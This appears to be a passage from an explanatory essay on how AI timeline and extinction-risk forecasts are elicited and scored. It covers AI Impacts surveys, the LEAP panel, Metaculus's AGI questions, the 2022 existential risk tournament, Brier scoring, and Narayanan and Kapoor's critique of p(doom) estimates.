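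These effects cast more doubt on the dates than on the trend. AI Impacts used both formats in each round, so the format can't easily explain why the forecast date became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even the format that produces later dates gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. Surveying more conferences doesn't explain the change either, because 2023 respondents from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

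### Turning many answers into one date

Each respondent gives three year-probability pairs, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to the three pairs. It then averages all the curves and finds the year when the average reaches 50%.

The pooled date, when the respondents' average probability reaches 50%, can differ from the typical respondent's own date. Suppose three researchers give chances of 90%, 45% and 15% that the machines will exist by 2047. The average is 50%, so the pooled date is 2047, even though two of the three think the machines will probably arrive later.

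Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting and averaging both require judgement. A gamma curve, for instance, always approaches 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks machines may never do every job. It also fills in values beyond the last answer. The 2023 survey's date for full automation was 93 years away, but the questions that specified years usually stopped at 50.

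A larger sample makes the average more precise, but it doesn't mean respondents agree more. This is why the 2023 forecast had a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one, even though individual answers still varied widely.

The 272 risk experts used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, they rated each risk anonymously, saw how the others had reasoned, and revised their ratings. Panelists can correct misunderstandings this way, but their final answers are no longer independent of one another.

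### The questions about extinction

In 2023 AI Impacts asked every respondent to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst was 5% and the mean 9%. It also gave each respondent one of three more direct questions:

| Probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from | Answers | Share giving at least 10% |
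|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%. Losing control of AI is one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so the second event can't be more likely than the first, but its median was twice as high. The shares in the table differ by only four percentage points, but people favour round numbers, so a few more answers of 10% can move the median from 5% to 10%.

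The same thing seems to have happened between surveys. According to Portfolio, the median for the first question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the share of respondents giving at least 10% across all three questions rose only from about 47% to 51%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed these questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replied that every respondent had considered outcomes like extinction in two different ways, and that all four versions of the question had produced similar answers. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular wording. But all four versions ask for a percentage, and changing the answer format can affect responses far more than changing the wording.

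In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates who estimated the risk of extinction as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the institute asked for odds in the form "one in X" and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less susceptible to the effect of the question's wording because of their training in mathematics and knowledge of the subject. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, the opposite of what one would expect if experience with small probabilities lowered the answers.

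An open question gives a different result. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. But a newspaper could report that half of researchers fear catastrophe or that hardly any do, depending on which result it used.

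Answers about policy need the same care. In the 2024 survey, 34% of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and another 34% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have changed in the almost two years between the surveys, but they are different surveys, so their results alone can't show by how much.

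### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a fixed panel the kind of questions that AI Impacts puts to a new sample each time. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it weights to match the US population. It planned monthly waves of questions until 2028. Because the same people answer repeatedly, a change in the median is less likely to come from a change in the sample. Most questions also have outcomes that anyone can check, so the institute can score the panel's accuracy later.

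Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Profession explains little of the disagreement. The institute compared pairs of professional groups on questions related to the speed of progress, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20.

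Forecast dates still depend on which event people are asked about. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the 2026 survey that produced the 2050 forecast for AGI. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037.

### How 23% of a panel became a 23% chance

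In the first wave, the institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. On average, the experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

The institute asked about votes because no measurement can settle whether the world resembles a page-long description. A vote gives a definite result, so the institute can reward accurate forecasts. In November 2025, however, it published the answer to this question about votes as a "23% chance" of rapid progress by 2030.

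A share of votes and a probability are different quantities. An expert might be certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. She would answer 23%, though she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". A colleague might see a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone will call them rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. His expected share is 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0%, so he would also answer 23%.

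Many other beliefs give the same expected share. An expert could see a 46% chance that exactly half the panel will choose "rapid" and a 54% chance that nobody will, which also gives 23%. An expected share of 23% is therefore compatible with any chance from zero to 46% that at least half the panel will choose "rapid". The only event that must have a probability of 23% is that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose it.

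*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, used a volcano example to illustrate an ambiguity in LEAP's question. Suppose someone asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The experts will all know, so the share will be about 0% or 100%. A forecaster who gives the eruption a 51% chance might answer 100%, because that is the more likely share, or 51%, because that is the probability-weighted average. LEAP's question did not specify whether forecasters should give the most likely share or the average.

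One of the LEAP report's authors agreed on the forum that the institute should have said "best matching", but at first defended presenting the results as probabilities. Then titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 model, persuaded the institute that it had made an error. By 2 December it had corrected both the report and its announcement to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The old version had already spread, and in a post that month the blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) wrote that there was "only a 23% chance".

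### Was the slow scenario slow?

The correction did not resolve the forum post's first complaint, that even the slowest scenario described AGI or something close to it. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and plan and book a week's family holiday. Household robots make coffee and load the dishwasher, slowly and with some human help. The author worried that calling this scenario "slow" would raise the expectations of panelists, who had no option for a world in which AI stagnates.

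The LEAP author answered that "best matching" also covers anything slower than the slow scenario, that the question was never meant to capture extremes, and that the survey contained many other questions. Some panelists had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

His reply explains how a sceptic should vote, but it doesn't rule out the suspected bias. To measure that bias, the institute would have to give some panelists a version with a stagnation scenario and compare the answers. The 28% for slow progress also combines people who expect modest improvement with people who expect almost none.

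The software part of the scenario now looks less ambitious than the critic thought. Six months after the complaint, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, although METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs. The critic had a better case on robots, because Metaculus forecasters did not expect household robots of this kind until mid-2032.

### Metaculus's two tests for AGI

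Metaculus relies on tests chosen in advance. It has two main questions about AGI, one for "weakly general AI" and one for the "first general AI system". In each case a single, unified system has to pass all four tests.

| Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the type used for the silver Loebner Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person | Pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
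| Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Match the top quarter of students in the SAT mathematics exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |

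The rules give forecasters something definite to predict, but they leave out most of what people want to know about AGI. Neither question requires a system to hold down a job, carry out a research project, cost less than a worker or affect the economy. A system could pass the weaker set and be of little use in an office, or do most office work and fail the stronger set because it can't build a model car.

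Grace and colleagues note that the Metaculus median for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. By early 2026 it had risen to about 2033. The date for weakly general AI also moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while AI systems were reaching the top of one benchmark after another.

Metaculus forecasters don't have to explain their forecasts, so there is no official reason when the median moves. The written rules and the fact that the question stayed open are on record, but any explanation of why forecasters changed their minds is a guess.

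Part of the shift could come from the passage of time alone. In August 2025, a forecaster might be certain that the event will happen within four years and think it equally likely at any time in that period. Her median is then August 2027. If a year passes without the event and she learns nothing else, she spreads her probability over the remaining three years, and her median moves to February 2028 even though she has become no more pessimistic about AI.

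The rules may also have become harder to satisfy in practice. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, so someone would have to organise a comparable test. AI companies train on internet text that probably contains more than ten SAT exams, and they have little reason to train a special system without them. Forecasters who once expected the moderators to overlook such details may no longer do so. Better scores on other benchmarks would not remove these obstacles, so a forecaster could be more impressed by AI than a year earlier and still have good reason to choose a later date.

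## What the record of checked forecasts shows

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI in 2050 until then. But forecasters have also made hundreds of shorter-range predictions about AI, covering test scores, computing power and the number of research papers, and the outcomes of many are known. The forecasters usually did better than chance, but they underestimated progress on AI tests and overestimated it on several other measures.

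### How to score a probability

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most common scoring rule in 1950, for weather forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Forecasters average it over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25.

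Suppose a gardener believes that the chance of frost tonight is q, but tells her neighbour that it is p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A forecaster expects her best Brier score, where lower is better, when she states the probability she believes. If she believes p and states q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on what she states, and the first is zero only when q equals p. If she believes 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she states 70%, 0.25 if she states 90%, and 0.30 if she states 100%.

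The Brier score rewards honest forecasts because it squares the gap between forecast and outcome. If it used the plain gap, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Lower scores are better, so she would do best to exaggerate. Even with squaring, the score doesn't protect against exaggeration in a contest with a single prize for first place, because a forecaster who exaggerates and gets lucky can beat everyone who was honest.

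Brier scores are comparable only if they use the same scale and cover the same questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that random guessing would have scored 0.53 on one year of the project's questions. A score that high is possible because Brier's original formula adds up the squared gap between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, which gives a yes-or-no question twice the score it would get if only one answer were counted.

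### An early comparison of dates

Older predictions about AI rarely came with probabilities, so researchers could only compare dates. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of 95 predictions of human-level AI to a single year. They used the midpoint if a prediction gave a range, the 50% year if it gave one, and the median expert's answer if it collected several experts' opinions. Phrases such as "during this century" could mean a range or a deadline, so they decided those cases individually.

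Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of lay people, and that current predictions looked like earlier ones that had already failed. Commentators often cited this as proof that experts have no special knowledge of AI timelines. But in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced the similarity between experts and lay people to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

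Current forecasts resemble failed ones in that both place AI a similar number of years ahead. This is weaker evidence against the current forecasts than it seems. People who predicted this in 1970 were wrong, but that alone can't show whether people who predict it now are wrong too.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast threats to humanity and try to change each other's minds. Some of the institute's posts, including one written with Hadshar, reverse these numbers. But another, written with Williams, reports that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so there cannot have been only 80.

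The institute recruited the superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a company that runs forecasting contests. It found the experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that movement take existential risk unusually seriously, so the experts were probably more worried about it than a typical specialist in their fields.

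*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone, then debated in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated again and submitted new forecasts. Each team also wrote up its strongest arguments and main disagreements.

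Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers paid for persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of smaller events and correct guesses about other participants' forecasts.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives the definitions. A catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and the median expert 20%. The medians for extinction were much lower:

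| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Natural or engineered pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% |

The rows don't add up to the total, because people answered each question separately. The pathogen estimates came from a survey at the end, without written arguments, because the institute feared that debate would spread dangerous ideas. Only seven biorisk experts completed that survey.

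The disagreement about AI was not mainly about whether AGI would arrive this century. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2100 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 87%. When the organisers later asked superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%.

Yet the two groups may have pictured different things. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be a cheap and full substitute for human labour, or would transform the economy to a similar degree. Many who expected Bostrom to announce AGI probably expected something weaker.

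### Why so few people changed their minds

Four months of debate hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if the participants were weighing clues about the distant future in a disciplined way. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence to support what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will know the answer for decades. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

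The same pattern would appear if those participants had good reasons to expect slow change at first and fast change later. The debate also wasn't a very good test of whether arguments can persuade. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more concerned about AI, recalled that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning in his part of the tournament. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

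Other participants complained about the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then had forgotten most of his reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who volunteered for such an odd project and stayed to the end were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including that AI could kill everyone. The institute could test this by giving participants a personality questionnaire.

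### An olympiad medal and other surprises

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of 172 questions that the institute could check by September 2025. The total of 172 presumably counts different dates and parts of the original 59 questions separately. In July 2025 AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%.

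The event happened, so the outcome counts as 1. The superforecasters' Brier score is therefore (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If AI had fallen short, both groups would have scored excellently, with about 0.0005 for the superforecasters and 0.007 for the experts.

By the Brier score, the experts did only slightly better than the other group, although they had given the correct outcome 3.7 times as much probability. Forecasters also use logarithmic scores, which reflect that ratio. The result gives someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI a reason to favour the experts, but a single question is weak evidence.

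The other three AI results that the institute highlights point the same way. The figures are the probabilities that each group gave to what then happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

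Multiplying the probabilities for these four events gives a joint chance of about one in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about one in 500 for the experts. That calculation assumes the events were independent, but better language models improved every score, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake about language models than four separate mistakes about tests.

The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

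In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better results on AI may have come from knowing the field or just from expecting faster technological progress in general, and we can't tell which from these questions.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual, and perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

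The questions favoured those rules, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Still, expert judgement did no better here, which matters for anyone who rejects a trend in favour of it. The result gives more support to forecasts that extend METR's time horizons a year or two ahead than to those that extend them far beyond the tasks METR has tested.

### Accuracy and views on extinction

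The institute had hoped to use short-range results to judge whose long-range estimates to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by their short-range accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The tournament doesn't support giving more weight to either the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk or the experts' higher ones. Before it, one could argue that superforecasters had the better record and that their estimates therefore deserved more weight.

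The test was too weak to rule out a modest correlation between forecasting skill and views on risk. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of the difference between individual scores. If skill explained a quarter of the variation in scores and luck explained the rest, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 169 people. The questions also ranged from hydrogen prices to bioweapons, and someone good at predicting hydrogen prices may have no special insight into AI.

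The institute also had a measure that didn't require waiting for outcomes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict each other's judgements. Participants who predicted these most accurately gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues also found that people strongly concerned about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

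A forecaster who misjudges what colleagues think may misjudge other things too, but can still be right about AI. Conversely, members of a group that shares a mistake will be good at predicting each other's answers. In 2022, a superforecaster who guessed that other superforecasters gave AI little chance of olympiad gold would have scored well for predicting their answers, even though the group was wrong.

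### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 had resolved. In the analysis Open Philanthropy (2023) published, the forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks. They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. One explanation is that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind.

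The analyst offered this explanation but also doubted it. Some computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations rather than AI. The number of new papers in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

The forecasts were only slightly better than chance on average. Metaculus scored them with a logarithmic rule under which spreading probability evenly over the possible range earns zero. They averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero.

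When forecasters were too optimistic, they were also much too confident. The true value in these cases was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. For a calibrated crowd, only a fifth of the values below the median should fall below the 10th percentile.

Forecasts made about two years ahead did no worse than those made less than a year ahead. An earlier, smaller Metaculus tournament, which drew on top forecasters and AI safety experts, had a much better average of 1.77 and no sign of bias. The difference could be due to the forecasters or to easier questions.

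Metaculus has defended its wider record on AI against a claim that its forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions were close to chance, objecting that a Brier score of 0.207 is not akin to a coin flip. A calibrated forecaster who answered every question with 71% or 29% would get about that score. It shows some knowledge, but not much, and is worse than the site's average across all subjects.

### A five-year forecast that lasted weeks

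The institute's standing panel, LEAP, has had a similar surprise. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted.

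A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. The best four earlier systems had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the problems AI systems had already solved. With so few problems, a system that scores 33% could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

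This makes the improvement less dramatic, but the forecast was still too low. Panelists had to predict the best published score, and the institute says the question will now resolve at 33% or higher. A forecaster who understood the test would have given high scores more probability to allow for a lucky result on a short set of problems. A quarter of the superforecasters did predict at least 60% by 2030.

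### When forecasters grade themselves

The AI Futures Project has graded the first year of its scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, developments that the scenario expected to take 24 months would take about 37. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised the 65% figure upward.

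This miss was in the opposite direction from LEAP's. It is also a different kind of result, because Lifland and Kokotajlo compared events with a story. The 65% pace doesn't test a probability, so it can't be given a Brier score. Scott Alexander had told readers that events would probably move more slowly than in the scenario. The first year provides little evidence about the scenario's boldest claim, that AI will greatly accelerate its own development, because most of that acceleration comes later in the story.

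Forecasters who grade their own work know what they meant, and readers can compare a published grade with the original text. Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for publishing a result that showed they had expected too much. But they had to decide which predictions to count, how much weight to give each one, and how to turn a loosely worded passage into a percentage. Someone else could make different choices and calculate a different pace from the same events.

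Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute also analyse their own records, but with less room for judgement, because they wrote their questions in advance, recorded each probability and mostly scored the answers by formula. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent bodies test influential models and compare their predictions with outcomes. For a scenario, an outside grader could list and weight its predictions on the day of publication, before anyone knows which will prove accurate.

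### From benchmarks to society

Most of these AI questions concerned test scores, computing power, publications and company valuations, while public debate is about jobs, medicine and survival. A good record on these questions would be a reason to trust someone's forecasts on those topics only if the same skill works for both.

Forecasting skill may not carry over even between neighbouring subjects. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, summarises earlier research as showing that skill in one field doesn't necessarily transfer to another, and that specialists are often poor forecasters in their own field. The superforecasters of 2022 had earned their title mainly on questions about other subjects, and they predicted the results of AI tests less accurately than the experts did.

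*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that tournament questions have clear terms and measurable answers, unlike most real situations. A forecaster asked whether an AI system will pass an exam by December knows what counts as a pass. Someone asked whether AI will transform medicine must first decide which changes would count, then guess what hospitals, regulators and patients will do, neither of which a benchmark question requires.

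Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, and Williams calls it an open question whether their skill extends to the tournament's longer-range forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* already relies on those forecasts, treating them as the "gold standard" for estimating the future risk of biological catastrophes, though it adds that they aren't necessarily correct.

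The Metaculus results are the closest thing to evidence on social change, and they suggest that forecasters can underestimate AI's test scores and still overestimate their consequences. This evidence is weak because a technology company's share price is a poor measure of social change. Someone who correctly predicted that AI would win olympiad gold hasn't shown any ability to predict unemployment. A sceptic about unemployment who was wrong about the olympiad also can't use slow adoption as an excuse for that error.

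Better tests will come in 2030, when the 2022 tournament resolves its questions about employment in rich countries, the software industry's share of the American economy, and whether Bostrom says that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would say so and domain experts 9%, though only five domain experts answered.

LEAP panelists forecast the share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies who have up to a year of experience. That share is now 7%, down from 15% in 2023. The median expert expects it to be 7.8% in 2040, and the median superforecaster 10%. Even an accurate forecast would not establish the cause, because some panelists expect AI to keep the share low and others blame the wider economy.

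## Whether a probability of catastrophe carries information

People who worry about AI often ask each other for their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their p(doom), so a government can't use the results to decide whom to believe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), arguing that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers because nobody can justify one to a person who doubts it.

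### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster can start from similar past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that using a different set of records might change the result by 20%. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro, a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can learn from these cases how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

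Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a tested theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI researchers have no comparable theory. Some use the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI needs, but even a correct estimate would leave the chance of losing control unknown.

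Even plenty of data may not be enough. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal gives the example of terrorism, where researchers catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found a regular relationship between an attack's death toll and its frequency. titotal extended this relationship to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years, but advised readers not to take the figure very seriously. The fitted line covers death tolls that span a factor of about a thousand, and the extrapolation extends it by another factor of ten million. A very slight downward bend in the line would make the estimated probability a thousand times smaller.

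The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that, after months of debate, the tournament's high-end estimates from AI experts were still at least 100 times the low-end estimates from superforecasters. They read the forecasters' written reasons and found the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion also depends on the political premise that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models. They don't think an unjustified probability estimate can provide that explanation. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and they think forecasts of benchmarks or economic effects can be useful to governments. For extinction risk, they want governments to choose measures that do some good even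 if the risk is negligible.

### What a track record could show

If forecasters had good records on events like an AI catastrophe, people could trust their judgement without understanding the reasoning behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one can have such a record.

Suppose someone wants to test an estimate that the risk of catastrophe is 3%, because she suspects that it is lower. By the usual convention, she can reject the estimate if her observations would occur less than 5% of the time at that level of risk. The chance of n independent cases without a catastrophe would be 0.97ⁿ, which falls to 0.05 when n is about 98. She would need to observe about 98 separate civilisations that had developed advanced AI, all of which survived. To reject the superforecasters' 0.38%, she would need nearly 800. Years without a catastrophe are a poor substitute, because the technology changes from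 year to year and most forecasters who fear a catastrophe expect it to come later.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the broader claim that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters judging events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability, and the other does the same except that he never goes below 1%. They calculate that an examiner would need around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or around a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better average score.

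These totals are so large because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions. Most of the difference between their scores therefore comes from luck in which events they were given. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a probability below 1%, and about a thousand of those are enough to tell the forecasters apart under either scoring rule. A hospital or an insurer could collect that many. But a forecaster who did well on surgical complications might still know nothing about AI, so the argument about track records depends on the earlier one about reference classes.

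Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules inflate estimates. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so they think a forecaster with a range in mind will choose the higher end. In a footnote they say more exactly that she does best by stating the mean of her range. If she finds 0.1% and 10% equally plausible, she should say 5.05%. Her own beliefs imply that probability, so stating it doesn't inflate her estimate.

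### The case for stating a number

A product manager at Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that everyone makes claims about the future, and that numbers make those claims clearer. One of their own examples supports this. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve "techno-optimist" for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, they might have thought she agreed with them. They instead conclude that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

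Explicit numbers also let readers find contradictions in a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. He gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. The chance of an attack followed by a catastrophe is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. That is ten times his figure for a catastrophe by any route, so at least one of his numbers is wrong.

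The Metaculus employee also valued the record of how a forecast changes. In December 2021, the site's forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They reached 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that a crowd can weigh evidence as it arrives, but forecasters of extinction don't have many earlier cases to draw on or a question that resolves in less than three months, as these forecasters did.

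Another objection, from a reader of the essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary, and add that "they are likely to increase x-risk". That is itself a forecast about extinction, and they give no reference class, theory or track record for it in the essay. The reader also asked why they test policies only on the assumption that the risk is negligible, when a policy should also help if the risk is high.

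Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a footnote that advocates of restrictions must defend their high estimates because they use them to justify limiting people's freedom, and that the other side has no equivalent duty. This is a reasonable rule about who should provide evidence, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller, and it can't support the claim that restrictions would backfire.

Even a very uncertain probability can be enough to make some decisions. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and has a one in ten chance of preventing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The measure is worth buying if the probability of such a catastrophe is above 0.1%. The tournament's superforecasters and experts disagreed about extinction by a factor of eight, but both medians were above that threshold. If the measure cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 1%, and their disagreement would matter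 because the medians fall on either side of it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that even the superforecasters may have overestimated the risk enormously.

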